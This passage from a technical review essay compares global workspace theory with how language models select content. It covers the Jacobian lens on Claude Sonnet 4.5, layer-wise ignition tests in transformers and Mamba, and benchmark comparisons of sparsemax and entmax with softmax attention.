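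A small calculation shows how. Suppose a vector holds a mixture of two contents, with a share $x$ of A and $1 - x$ of B, and suppose each layer replaces $x$ with

$$\frac{x^2}{x^2 + (1-x)^2}$$

Each layer applies a softmax to two scores, each equal to twice the logarithm of a share, so neither share reaches zero unless it starts there. A mixture that starts with 55% of A has 60% after one layer, then 69%, 83%, 96% and 99.8% after the next four. A mixture that starts with 45% of A has 0.2% after five layers. The range of starting shares that leave A between 10% and 90% shrinks with depth, from 80 percentage points before the first layer to 14 after three layers and 3 after five.

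The rule is invented for illustration, but it shows that repeated amplification is enough to produce a near-exclusive outcome. The amplification here comes from depth, whereas in Dehaene and Changeux's simulation it came from feedback over time.

### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

The main evidence that a trained language model selects in this way comes from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the concepts that the model is ready to put into words at each point in a text, whether or not it goes on to do so. Their tool is the Jacobian lens. For each layer $\ell$, it averages the effect of a small change in the residual stream on the final layer:

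$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at position $t$, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. The average covers 1,000 text samples, which removes effects specific to one context. Multiplying a residual stream vector by $J_\ell$ estimates its typical effect on the final layer, and the model's output matrix converts that estimate into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

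For a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the highest-scoring tokens in the middle layers include "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

The J-lens gives each token in the vocabulary a direction, called its J-lens vector. The J-space contains every vector that combines a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with nonnegative coefficients. The researchers chose the limit of 25 and fitted the combinations afterwards, so the sparsity is part of their description rather than an operation the model performs. They argue that the J-space acts as a workspace from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth.

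### Two countries in one vector

On the neuronal version of workspace theory, an ambiguous input should settle into one interpretation as it enters the workspace. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a token that was partly one country and partly another. A language model begins by looking up a vector for each token, called its embedding. They replaced one embedding with a blend of two,

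$$(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\, e_A$$

and raised $\alpha$ in steps from 0 to 1. They used 16 pairs of country names in 40 sentences, such as one about a sister who has always wanted to visit the country, and recorded the residual stream at the blended token in every layer.

For each layer they drew a line from the vector for pure B to the vector for pure A, and measured how far along it the blend lay:

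$$\text{share of A} = \frac{(h_\alpha - h_B)\cdot(h_A - h_B)}{\lVert h_A - h_B\rVert^2}$$

In the early layers this share rose roughly in proportion to $\alpha$. From about layer 38 it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched sharply between them at a threshold value of $\alpha$. The measurement does not use the Jacobian lens, so the lens cannot have created the threshold. But it ignores any part of the vector that lies off the line, so a share near 1 does not prove that every trace of B is gone.

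In the lens readout, neither country ranked high in the earliest layers. A few layers later, a country ranked high if the input was clear but not if it was ambiguous. By layer 38, one of the two ranked high even for the most ambiguous blends, so ambiguity seems to have delayed entry but not prevented it.

At the most ambiguous blend, individual prompts still tended to resolve to one country or the other in the middle and late layers, especially in the J-space. This resembles the two clusters of trials that Dehaene and Changeux found with a stimulus near the threshold, but the variation has a different source. In a brain, the same stimulus can trigger ignition on one trial and not on the next. A model run twice on the same blend in the same sentence gives the same vectors, apart from rounding, so its clusters reflect differences between sentences and country pairs.

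The design also makes the countries compete only with each other. As $\alpha$ falls, A gets weaker and B gets stronger, so one of them always has at least half the blend. The experiment tests which content wins, but not whether content that is too weak would fail to enter at all. Sparsemax has the same limitation, since it always gives the top position some weight.

Both countries occupy one position, and an attention head assigns weights to positions, so no attention function, even one that produces exact zeros, can favour A over B by changing the weight on that position. A weight of 0.3 on the blended token passes on 0.3 times a value vector computed from the whole blend, and a weight of zero drops both countries. Attention can still bring in words from the rest of the sentence that favour one country, but turning a blend into a choice needs some other nonlinear step, most plausibly in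 the parts of each layer that process every position alone.

This counts against the idea that selection requires zeros in the attention weights. However, it is not evidence that softmax attention can choose cleanly between contents at different positions, as sparsemax and top-k do.

### How much the J-space holds

Gurnee and colleagues estimated the capacity of the J-space by rebuilding residual stream vectors from J-lens vectors, adding one at a time until the next one helped no more than a random direction would. The median in the workspace layers was about 25 vectors. After subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain, these vectors together explained less than 10% of the variance in the residual stream, so most of what the model represents lies outside the J-space.

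Counting vectors probably overstates the number of separate contents. After the model had read only the word "shark", the readout included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". For a more functional measure, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words and checked the readout at every comma. They counted a list word as present if it ranked among the top 25 tokens in at least one workspace layer.

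When the words in the list were unrelated, only about six of those read so far were present at any comma. That number stayed flat as the list grew because older words dropped out. At a single layer, only one or two were present. When the words came from one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list was present after the first few items, including words the model had not read yet. The researchers interpret this as the model representing the category through its members rather than remembering dozens of separate items.

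The threshold of 25 limits how much any one layer can add to such a count. It can't explain the figure of six, though, because the lists of related words went far beyond six under the same rule. The limit on unrelated words looks like a real capacity limit, and a tighter one than sparsemax provides, since a sparsemax head would give weight to all of a thousand tied positions.

New contents also displaced old ones. When eight colours followed eight animals, a single colour was enough for colour words to dominate the readout and for most of the animals to disappear. In lists of four 20-word blocks, each category stayed throughout its block and disappeared within the first few words of the next block. Individual words lasted much longer than that within a block, so the change of category removed them, not just the passing of time.

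The model could keep two concepts in the J-space at the same position when told to think about both, but it had difficulty with a multi-step arithmetic problem while also keeping another concept there. So the limit may depend on how demanding the contents are as well as how many there are.

These counts each apply to a single position, and later positions can still attend to words that have dropped out of the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues found that the top concept in the readout stays the same across neighbouring positions in the workspace layers more often than it would if the positions were shuffled. This is some evidence for a shared selection, but it shows only that positions often agree, while a workspace in the theory's sense would require them to agree.

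### How the task changes what enters

The same text can put different contents in the J-space depending on what the model has to do with it. In one experiment, the model read short passages with lines of a fixed width. When it continued a passage, it broke lines at about the right place, which requires tracking the number of characters per line, but number words were almost absent from the lens readout. When the model was asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the readout. They appeared most often when it had to give the first letter of the number, which requires holding the number for a further step.

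Gurnee and colleagues then used the J-lens vectors to replace every number in the forties with the corresponding one in the sixties. For one passage, this changed the reported length from 46 to 65 and the first letter from F to S, but the line breaks stayed where they were. The results were similar across 11 passages.

The character count in this experiment behaves much as unconscious content should. It stays out of the J-space during an automatic task but still influences behaviour by another route, as masked numbers did in experiments Dehaene and Naccache described in 2001. It can also enter the J-space when a task requires it.

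A further experiment tested whether the part of a concept that lies outside the J-space can affect what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues took the vector for a concept, such as a sport the model was thinking of, and split it into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance. Replacing it with that of a different concept put the new concept among the model's top five outputs on 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they replaced the remainder instead. When they also held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values, so that the new concept could not enter the J-space later, the remainder's effect fell to zero.

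This form of exclusion doesn't depend on attention weights. Both components are in the same vector at the same position, so any head that attends to that position receives both, but they point in different directions. If a weight matrix reads only one direction in the residual stream, a vector at right angles to that direction has no effect on its output, however long the vector is. Content that attention has passed on in full may therefore leave later parts of the network unaffected. In practice, directions in a trained model are rarely at exact right angles, so a small effect usually remains.

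### The heads that relay J-space contents

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for attention heads that carry J-space contents from one position to another. A suitable head should amplify J-lens vectors and copy each one instead of turning it into another. They ranked the heads in the workspace layers on both criteria and called the top 1% broadcast heads. Most were in the first half of those layers.

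They then set the output of these heads to zero and compared the effect with removing equally many random heads from the same layers:

| Measure | Broadcast heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Top 25 J-lens tokens that stay in the top 25, at the most affected layers | 67% | 86% |
| Positions where the predicted next token changes | 5% | 2% |

Removing the broadcast heads disturbed the J-space far more than it disturbed ordinary text prediction. In another experiment, the researchers added a concept's J-lens vector to the residual stream while the model read a question about whether it detected an injected thought. The model named the concept on 54% of trials with the broadcast heads intact and on 9% with them removed. Removing random heads did not reduce the rate.

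So a small group of heads helps determine which concepts are in the J-space at each position. But the experiment turns whole heads off and does not test how they divide their weight among positions. A broadcast head could put nearly all its weight on one token or spread it over hundreds.

The effect of the task suggests something like attentional selection to Gurnee and colleagues, but they say they have not found what causes a representation to enter the J-space. This is the largest gap in the case. They have shown that the contents are few, displace one another and depend on the task, but the computation that selects them could still include an exact zero.

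### Dehaene and Naccache's assessment

In their 2026 commentary, Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark in consciousness research and accept that J-space contents are globally available to the rest of the network. They were also intrigued that J-space activity is "spiky", with a few strong activations and many weak ones, because they would expect this pattern from a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols. The study was still changing when they wrote, partly because of their questions.

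In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache objected that the study had shown limited capacity but not ignition, which requires abrupt, competitive, all-or-none entry. After Gurnee and colleagues added the experiment with blended countries, Dehaene and Naccache noted that the J-space quickly moves to an all-or-none representation of one possibility. They still kept the heading under which they say that ignition remains to be fully demonstrated. That seems right, since the blend experiment covers the competition between two contents but not the threshold for entry by a single one.

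They also thought 25 concepts was a lot compared with human working memory. They suggested that the method inflates the number, because several tokens can describe one object or scene, and that the contents might be better understood as a single state of mind. The later experiments with word lists supported this. Their update describes the J-space as holding one or two coherent ideas per layer and about six in total. It also reports that the model's performance fell only moderately when it did arithmetic while keeping a concept active, and that it is still unclear whether the model's limits resemble human ones.

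The brain's workspace also sustains its contents through recurrent loops, which a single pass through a transformer lacks. Dehaene and Naccache allow that successive layers might imitate this. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a network without loops can reproduce any recurrent computation, up to as many steps as it has layers. The amplification rule at the start of this section is a recurrent computation because it repeats the same step.

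Dehaene and Naccache's doubts are about how a content's presence changes as its input gets stronger, not about the attention weights. Exact zeros would not settle them, since sparsemax produces exact zeros but lets contents in gradually. Claude's middle layers may leave traces of the losing country and still come closer to the abrupt switch that the theory predicts.

### Steepness across layers in open models

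The study of Claude does not establish which attention function the model uses, so it does not show that softmax attention is enough for selection. Testing that requires models whose designs are public. Gurnee and colleagues mention one precedent, in which Janiak and colleagues gradually moved a model's input from one point to another. Middle-layer representations stayed nearly constant within each region and changed sharply at the boundaries between regions.

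Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, compared 12 open models. Nine were standard transformers from the GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma 2 families, which use softmax attention. One was Huginn-3.5B, which runs the same block of layers repeatedly. The other two were Mamba models, which have no attention. Rahbar masked a varying fraction of the input tokens and trained a simple classifier at each layer to read off a linguistic property, such as whether a sentence was grammatical. The index is the steepness $\beta$ of an S-shaped curve fitted to the classifier's accuracy across the layers:

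$$f(\ell) = y_{\min} + \frac{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ell - \ell_0)}}$$

A high value means the property becomes readable abruptly at some depth $\ell_0$. The standard transformers averaged 130.0 and the Mamba models 68.7, and Rahbar attributes the difference to attention acting as a global broadcast. As a control, shuffling the classifiers' training labels lowered the average from 113.1 to 11.8.

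There are several reasons to doubt the comparison. The reported Mamba average is lower than the scores of both Mamba models, 111.5 and 78.9, which is impossible for an average of the two. Averaging the listed scores gives about 149 for the standard transformers and 95 for Mamba, a smaller gap in the same direction. The higher Mamba score is also above those of the smallest GPT-2 and Pythia models. Of the 504 fitted curves, 116 hit the maximum of 300 that Rahbar allowed, but leaving these out widened the relative gap, to 77.2 against 36.4, so the ceiling does not explain it.

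A more basic problem is that one measurement per layer may be too coarse to compare the transitions. Rahbar gives the transition width as $4.39/\beta$ layers, which is 0.03 and 0.06 of a layer for the two reported averages. Measurements one layer apart can't distinguish those widths. Elsewhere the paper describes the unit as a fraction of total depth, in which case the transitions take about 3% and 6% of the network. That would be about 1.6 and 3.1 layers in a 48-layer model, but less than one layer in a 12-layer model, so the problem remains for the shallower models.

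Most of the predictions Rahbar had registered in advance failed:

- Steepness did not rise steadily with model size. In the Pythia family it peaked at 1.4 billion parameters and was lower at 6.9 billion.
- It did not rise steadily with the strength of the input. Several models had their steepest curves when most or all of the tokens were masked.
- Huginn did not come first, as its recurrence had led Rahbar to expect. It scored 111.0 across its depth, and 234.8 when Rahbar measured across repetitions of its block instead.
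- In one of two Pythia models, steepness jumped early in training, well before the event that Rahbar had expected to cause it. The other showed no clear jump.

The failed prediction about input strength matters most. In the brain, ignition is an abrupt change in response as the stimulus gets stronger. Rahbar's index measures an abrupt change from layer to layer with the stimulus fixed, and either change can occur without the other. In the amplification example, the response to a 55% mixture grows gradually over five layers, yet the final layer's response switches almost completely when the input changes from 45% to 55%. A steep curve for a fully masked input cannot show content entering a workspace, because the input has no content left.

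### A test without attention

Mamba provides the cleanest test of whether selection needs zeros in attention, because it has no attention weights at all. It carries information along a text in a recurrent state, a set of numbers that each layer updates at every token:

$$s_t = A_t\, s_{t-1} + B_t\, x_t$$

Here $x_t$ comes from the current token, and the model adjusts the update to its input. In the first two versions of Mamba, the factors in $A_t$ that shrink the old state are exponentials, so, like softmax weights, they can become very small without reaching zero.

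Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, applied the Jacobian lens to the residual stream and recurrent state of three generations of Mamba. For comparison, they included Pythia-2.8B, a softmax transformer, and Nemotron-3.5, which combines Mamba-2 layers with attention. They repeated the country-pair test and reported a "10–90 width" for each model, where a smaller number means a sharper switch. If this is the range of blends over which the response goes from 10% to 90%, a response that rose in proportion to the blend would have a width of 0.8.

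| Model | Attention | Width in residual stream | Width in recurrent state | Earlier list words still readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | softmax | 0.41 | none | 2.1 |
| Mamba-1 2.8B | none | 0.30 | 0.98 | 7.5–8.3 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | none | 0.23 | 0.92 | 6.7–7.2 |
| Mamba-3 1.5B | none | 0.94 | 0.95 | 5.9–6.9 |
| Nemotron-3.5 | in some layers | 0.37 | 0.85 | 3.1–4.7 |

In the residual stream, Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 switched more sharply than the softmax transformer of about the same size. A network can therefore move from a blend towards a choice without attention weights. Other operations, such as ReLU, could produce zeros, but Pythia and Mamba use GELU and SiLU, which give small, nonzero outputs for most negative inputs.

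This also goes against Rahbar's conclusion that abrupt transitions come from attention. The results do not strictly contradict each other, because Rahbar measured steepness across layers, while Wang and Reid measured it across blends, which is closer to ignition.

However, Mamba-3 showed no sharp switch in its residual stream, and no model showed one in its recurrent state. In a pure Mamba model, one position influences later ones mainly through that state, so the part of the network that carries contents along the text stayed graded. Pythia's width of 0.41 is about half what simple tracking would give, a much less decisive switch than Claude's. The sharpest result Wang and Reid list, 0.10 for Qwen3.6-27B, comes from their earlier work, and they did not reproduce it. That model is about ten times the size of Pythia, which may matter more than the kind of attention. They caution that the models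 also differ in training data and ability, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of architecture.

The capacity results give less support for selection in Mamba. Wang and Reid counted how many earlier words from an 80-word list were still among the top five tokens in the readout of at least one layer. The recurrent models kept more words than Pythia, and far more than the 0.7 they quote for Qwen. Much of that capacity comes from the recurrent state, which works more like a store of past words than a bottleneck that forces new contents to replace old ones.

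A sharp switch also did not mean that a content was available for flexible use. Wang and Reid gave the models 90 two-step questions and replaced the unspoken intermediate concept with another, much as Gurnee and colleagues had replaced a spider with an ant. The three Mamba models each gave the answer that fitted the new concept on 6 or 7 trials, and Pythia did so on 5, but one or two trials would have counted as successes without any replacement. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, a similar replacement worked on 70% of trials. Competence explains part of the difference, since the Mamba models and Pythia each answered at most 27 of the 90 original questions correctly.

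Sharper switching did not go with greater availability for report either. Wang and Reid injected a word into each model, asked the model to name it, and supplied the start of an affirmative answer. With the injection in the residual stream, Mamba-1 never put the word first in 99 trials, although its residual stream had a fairly sharp switch. With the injection in the recurrent state, Mamba-3 put the word first in 49 of 101 trials and Nemotron in 93 of 99, even though both states responded gradually to the blended countries.

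## How exact sparsity compares with softmax in performance

Exact zeros in the attention weights could improve a network's selection even if it can select without them. If the small weights that softmax gives to losing positions interfere with the winner, exact zeros should help most when only a few of many positions matter. They should hurt performance when the answer depends on many positions at once. Researchers have compared sparse attention with softmax since 2016, but they often changed something else at the same time.

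### Early comparisons

Martins and Astudillo tested sparsemax on natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, and added one attention step over the words of the first sentence. Sparsemax got 82.20% of the test pairs right and softmax 82.08%. On the development set, used for tuning, softmax was ahead by 82.86% to 82.52%. A network without attention scored 80.99% on the test pairs. Attention therefore raised accuracy by only about one point, so a large difference between the two kinds of attention was unlikely.

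In 2019, Peters and colleagues replaced softmax in two places: the attention step, and the output layer that gives a probability to each possible next character or word. One of their tasks was to inflect words, for example to produce "drawn" from "draw" and the label "past participle". With about 10,000 training examples for each of 86 languages, the average accuracies were:

| Output layer | Softmax attention | 1.5-entmax attention | Sparsemax attention |
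|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 93.15% | 92.32% | 90.98% |
| 1.5-entmax | 94.36% | 94.44% | 94.05% |
| Sparsemax | 94.59% | 94.47% | 94.32% |

A sparse output layer raised accuracy in every column. Sparse attention made little difference when the output layer was also sparse, and lowered accuracy by up to 2.2 points when the output layer used softmax. But with only about 1,000 examples per language, sparse attention with a softmax output layer raised accuracy by about 0.6 points.

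Peters and colleagues found that translation models using 1.5-entmax in both attention and the output layer beat softmax models in all six language directions, for instance by 30.15 to 29.12 BLEU from Romanian to English. BLEU, the usual measure, runs from 0 to 100 and rises with the overlap between a model's translation and a human one. When they varied the two functions separately for German to English, most of the improvement came from the output layer, and sparser attention had a very small positive effect. Sparsemax, which is sparser than 1.5-entmax, scored below softmax from English to Japanese when used in both places, by 23.84 to 25.21. Still, a model could ignore most source words without losing accuracy. From German to English, 1.5-entmax attention gave weight to 5.55 source words on average, while softmax gave some to all 24.

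Correia and colleagues replaced softmax attention with $\alpha$-entmax in transformers for four translation tasks and changed nothing else. Fixing $\alpha$ at 1.5 changed BLEU by −0.13 to +0.56, depending on the task. Letting each head learn its own $\alpha$ raised BLEU on all four tasks, by 0.91 on English to German, which had by far the most training data, and by 0.11 to 0.19 on the other three. They report one score per model and no variation between training runs, so the smaller gains may be noise.

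All these models process single sentences, where softmax can already concentrate well. In a 25-word sentence, a word that scores 5 higher than each of the others gets 86% of the softmax weight.

### Why softmax weights flatten on long inputs

On longer inputs, the same lead buys less. A lead of 5 gives a position $e^5 \approx 148.4$ times the weight of each loser. If all the losers have equal scores, the winner's weight among $n$ positions is

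$$\frac{148.4}{148.4 + (n - 1)}$$

If one position's score leads all the others by 5 and the others are tied, softmax gives that position a weight of 0.60 among 100 positions and 0.13 among 1,000. Sparsemax gives it a weight of 1 in both cases, because a lead of 1 is enough.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, call this effect dispersion and prove that it is unavoidable as long as the scores stay within fixed limits. Suppose every score lies between $m$ and $M$, however long the input, and let $\delta = M - m$ be the spread. The numerator of the softmax formula is at most $e^M$, and the denominator has $n$ terms of at least $e^m$ each, so

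$$p_k \;\le\; \frac{e^M}{n\,e^m} = \frac{e^{\delta}}{n}$$

Since $\delta$ is fixed, this bound falls to zero as $n$ grows, even for the winner. The same reasoning gives a lower bound of $e^{-\delta}/n$. The weights can stay unequal. In the example, the winner has 148 times the weight of any one loser at every length, but its share of the total shrinks because the number of losers keeps growing.

The rest of the proof shows that the scores in a transformer are bounded. It assumes, as Hahn's result does, that the positional encodings are bounded. The vocabulary is also finite, so the input vectors lie in a bounded region. The feed-forward parts of each layer are continuous functions, which map a closed, bounded region to another one, and attention only takes averages, which cannot go beyond the values they average. The queries and keys are therefore bounded at every layer, and so are their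 dot products.

How soon this matters depends on the spread. Veličković and colleagues gave two of Google's open Gemma models about 4,000 tokens of code. In the smaller model, the spread averaged 5.69 across heads and ranged from 2.28 to 14.78. At the average spread, no position among 4,000 can get more than about 7% of the weight. At the largest, one position could still get 99.8%, and its maximum share would not fall to half until the input reached about 2.6 million tokens.

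### Two ways around dispersion

Entmax can avoid dispersion, but it doesn't always. Vasylenko and colleagues measure how spread out the weights are by dividing their Shannon entropy by $\log n$, its maximum for $n$ weights. For softmax with bounded scores, this ratio approaches 1 as the input grows. For entmax, the entropy is at most $\log |S|$, where $|S|$ is the size of the support. If the support grows no faster than $n^\beta$ for some $\beta$ below 1, the ratio is at most $\beta$ in the limit.

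The condition on the support is restrictive because the number of winners has to grow more slowly than the input. If a head always gives zero weight to 99% of positions and divides its weight equally among the rest, the ratio is 0.5 for 10,000 positions and 0.67 for a million, and it approaches 1 as the input grows.

Softmax can also keep attention from spreading out as the input grows, if the scores are multiplied by a factor that grows with the input. The same method lets softmax simulate hard attention. Nakanishi proposed it in 2025 as Scalable-Softmax, with a factor proportional to $\log n$. With a factor of $0.4 \log n$ and a score 5 above the others, the winner gets 0.99 of the weight among 100 positions and 0.999 among 1,000, but no weight is exactly zero. On long inputs, entmax therefore differs from ordinary softmax in both exact zeros and sharpness, so a fair test of exclusion should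 compare entmax with a softmax that can also sharpen.

### Finding the largest item

Finding the largest item in a set is about the simplest task that requires a single winner. Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with one softmax attention head to report a feature of the largest item, using training sets of at most 16 items. Its accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16 items, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384.

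Vasylenko and colleagues ran the same task with other attention functions. With 4,096 items, accuracy was 24.1% for ordinary softmax and 44.6% for sparsemax, but it was also 43.4% for softmax with a very low temperature and 44.7% for Scalable-Softmax. Nearly all of sparsemax's advantage on this task therefore came from being sharper, since a softmax of similar sharpness did about as well without any zeros.

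Moving closer to a single winner improved accuracy up to a point. Entmax scored 53.4% with $\alpha = 16$ but fell to 28.1% with $\alpha = 64$. Vasylenko and colleagues attribute the drop to training, since a head that gives all its weight to one position gets no gradient for its scores. Top-2 attention scored 48.3% and top-4 only 32.4%. The best result, 62.7%, came from 1.5-entmax with scores multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of items.

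Even the best method was wrong more than a third of the time, although entmax can give one position all the weight at any length. Part of the reason must be that scores are less reliable on large sets. With more items from the same range, the two largest are closer together, so a small scoring error is enough to put the wrong one first. Veličković and colleagues note that switching a trained model to hard attention lowers accuracy for this reason. When the right item comes second, softmax still passes on some of its content, while hard attention discards it.

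### Inputs longer than those in training

The largest advantages for exact zeros come from Vasylenko and colleagues' experiments with small transformers of 2 to 10 million parameters. They trained the models on inputs of 32 to 64 tokens and tested them on much longer ones. In one task, recall, the input is a list of keys and values followed by four keys, and the model must produce the matching values. In the others, it must copy, reverse or sort a sequence. An answer counts as correct only if every token is right.

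They also tested the learned scaling described earlier, in which each head adjusts its scores to the length of the input and the query, with both softmax and entmax. This gives the fair comparison, because both functions can then become sharper or flatter as needed:

| Task and test length | Softmax | Softmax with learned scaling | 1.5-entmax | 1.5-entmax with learned scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
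| Recall, 65,536 tokens | 3.0% | 21.7% | 9.3% | 95.3% |
| Copy, 4,096 tokens | 85.5% | 72.8% | 0% | 86.6% |
| Reverse, 256 tokens | 0% | 0% | 28.5% | 96.4% |
| Sort, 256 tokens | 0% | 9.4% | 57.8% | 79.7% |

When both used learned scaling, entmax outperformed softmax on all four tasks, and by a very wide margin on recall and reversal. This is the best evidence that removing losers entirely can help in a way that sharpening softmax does not. In recall, the 65,536 tokens include thousands of wrong keys, whose small softmax weights can add up.

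Entmax was much less successful without scaling. On recall at 16,000 tokens, it scored 66.8%, against 80.2% for plain softmax. Its performance on copying appears to have collapsed. The exact figures are doubtful because the paper lists the same series of results for copying and reversing, but its text also describes a clear drop. Copying needs less concentrated attention, and the scaled model learned to flatten its attention scores as inputs grew. Scalable-Softmax, which gives no token zero weight, did best on copying, with 95.8%.

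Selecting a fixed number of winners did not transfer well to longer inputs. Top-32 attention scored 99.9% on recall at 256 tokens, 45.9% at 512 and 6.2% at 1,024. The model may have been trained little on excluding positions, since a limit of 32 excludes at most half of a 64-token training input.

The way the results were selected makes the gaps look larger or more general than they are. Vasylenko and colleagues report the best of several runs for each method, and where possible they picked the saved version of each model that did best at eight times the training length. The figures therefore show what a method can reach, which may be well above its usual performance.

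The choice of positional encoding matters even more. In the table, half of the heads have no positional encoding, and the other half use ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. This mix seems to have hurt softmax on sorting. With no positional encoding in any head, softmax sorted 97.6% of 128-token sequences and 46.6% of 256-token sequences correctly, compared with 99.9% and 66.2% for plain entmax. With rotary encodings, which Llama 3 and many other language models use, every method failed on recall by 512 tokens and on reversal by 96, though entmax still scored 49.4% on recall at 128 tokens, compared with 3.1% for softmax.

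The tasks also differ in how much exclusion can improve the score. On three easier tasks, such as naming the token two positions back, softmax and entmax both scored close to 100% at every length with the mixed positional encoding.

### Language models trained with entmax

Vasylenko and colleagues then trained 420-million-parameter language models on inputs of 2,048 tokens. Softmax and entmax performed about equally on short tests of common sense and general knowledge, but differed at 16,000 tokens, eight times the training length. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. In the passkey test, the model must find a number hidden in filler text.

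| Measure at 16,000 tokens | Softmax | Scalable-Softmax | 1.5-entmax | 1.5-entmax with learned scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, arXiv papers | 12.71 | 12.31 | 10.07 | 10.01 |
| Perplexity, PubMed papers | 18.23 | 14.72 | 13.02 | 12.90 |
| Passkey found | 0.8% | 75.2% | 1.2% | 97.4% |

For predicting text, plain entmax was almost as good as scaled entmax and clearly better than softmax with or without scaling. For finding the passkey, however, plain entmax was as bad as plain softmax, and most of the improvement came from scaling. Entmax's advantage was mainly at lengths the model had not been trained on. At the training length, the perplexities on arXiv papers were close, at 17.10 for softmax and 16.86 for scaled entmax.

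*EntmaxKV* (Duarte, Couceiro and Treviso, 2026) compared larger models, with a billion parameters and a context of 32,000 tokens, on RULER, a set of 13 tests of retrieving, tracking and counting information in long inputs. At 4,000 tokens, the entmax model averaged 56.1 and the softmax model 46.4. At 32,000 tokens, the scores were 38.5 and 34.7.

The averages mask large differences on individual tests, some favoring entmax and others softmax. At 4,000 tokens, entmax scored 60.6 and softmax 16.3 on retrieving several values for one key. Softmax won 39.8 to 13.0 on one test of finding a key among many similar ones, but entmax won 29.6 to 10.0 on a related test. If exact zeros simply protected the winner from distractors, entmax should have won both of these tests. Because the comparison used only one model of each kind, some of these gaps may come from chance differences in training.

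### Leaving out positions after training

Duarte and colleagues were mainly interested in what happens when a trained model skips part of its input to save time. Let $\delta$ now stand for the total weight of the skipped positions. The full output $o$ is a mixture of two averages, $\tilde{o}$ over the positions that remain and $r$ over the skipped ones:

$$o = (1 - \delta)\,\tilde{o} + \delta\, r \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lVert o - \tilde{o} \rVert = \delta\, \lVert r - \tilde{o} \rVert \le 2B\delta$$

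where $B$ is the length of the longest value vector. Under softmax, $\delta$ is positive whenever the model skips anything. Under entmax, it is exactly zero if the model keeps every position in the support, and then the output does not change at all. A loser with zero weight is one that the program never needed to read.

They tested this by letting each query read only 1,024 tokens, in small blocks that a quick estimate ranked highest:

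| RULER average | All tokens | 1,024 tokens per query |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, 4,000-token inputs | 46.4 | 45.1 |
| Entmax, 4,000-token inputs | 56.1 | 55.7 |
| Softmax, 32,000-token inputs | 34.7 | 8.8 |
| Entmax, 32,000-token inputs | 38.5 | 36.2 |

At 32,000 tokens, the softmax model lost three quarters of its score when it could read only about 3% of the input, while the entmax model lost very little. Softmax's many tiny weights may have been carrying useful information, but the quick estimate can also miss tokens with large weights, and the averages can't separate the two causes. The result does show that a model trained with softmax may depend on more positions than the few with the largest weights.

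The entmax model's small loss varied widely between tests. One RULER test asks for the most common words in a long list, so no small set of positions contains the answer. At 16,000 tokens, the entmax model scored 23.0 on this test when it could read everything and 4.4 when limited to 1,024 tokens. Duarte and colleagues also built a selector that estimates the entmax threshold and reads as many blocks as seem to contain winners, which restored the score to 23.5. In workspace terms, a capacity limit on relevant positions removed most of the model's ability to count, while excluding irrelevant positions did no harm.

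### Block selection in larger models

In the largest models, selection works on blocks or uses a separate indexer, because applying entmax to every token takes too long. Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *DashAttention*, combine entmax and softmax in three steps:

1. The model summarises each block of tokens in a single key.
2. Each query applies 1.5-entmax to its scores for these summaries, which gives most blocks a weight of zero.
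3. The query applies softmax to the tokens in the remaining blocks, with a bonus for blocks that did well in step 2.

They started from existing softmax models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and continued training them on inputs of 16,000 tokens. For comparison, they did the same with full softmax attention and with two methods that select a fixed number of blocks, NSA and InfLLMv2. All the sparse methods skipped about 75% of the input. The RULER averages were:

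| Model size | Full softmax | NSA | InfLLMv2 | DashAttention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 66.6 | 48.3 | 62.4 | 64.9 |
| 3 billion | 69.2 | 49.0 | 62.8 | 67.7 |
| 8 billion | 85.3 | 55.0 | 78.9 | 83.6 |

DashAttention came within 1.7 points of full softmax at every size but never beat it. Full softmax also had a higher average on HELMET, a second long-input benchmark. On the hardest retrieval test in RULER, the largest model scored 86 with DashAttention and 96 with full softmax, so exclusion still removed information the model needed. DashAttention's lead over NSA and InfLLMv2 suggests that a variable number of winners works better than a fixed one, as in Duarte and colleagues' counting test. But the methods also summarise blocks differently, and only DashAttention lets gradients flow from the final output back into the selection.

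Another result doesn't fit well with the view that exact zeros improve performance. Huang and colleagues ran their DashAttention-trained models with full softmax. On RULER, these models scored 70.4, 71.9 and 86.7, higher than both the models trained with full softmax and the same models with exclusion switched on. On HELMET, they beat the models trained with full softmax at two of three sizes. Perhaps excluding blocks during training taught the models to score positions better, which helped even when nothing was excluded.

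In DeepSeek's much larger comparison, DeepSeek-V3.2 roughly matched its dense predecessor, which differs from it in architecture only in its attention. This is strong evidence that a frontier model can ignore most of a long input without getting worse, but weaker evidence that ignoring it helps the model think better. The selector learned to imitate dense attention, so it could at most be expected to preserve what the original model already did. It also excludes nothing when a query has fewer than 2,048 tokens before it, so a short question with a short answer does not test the selection.

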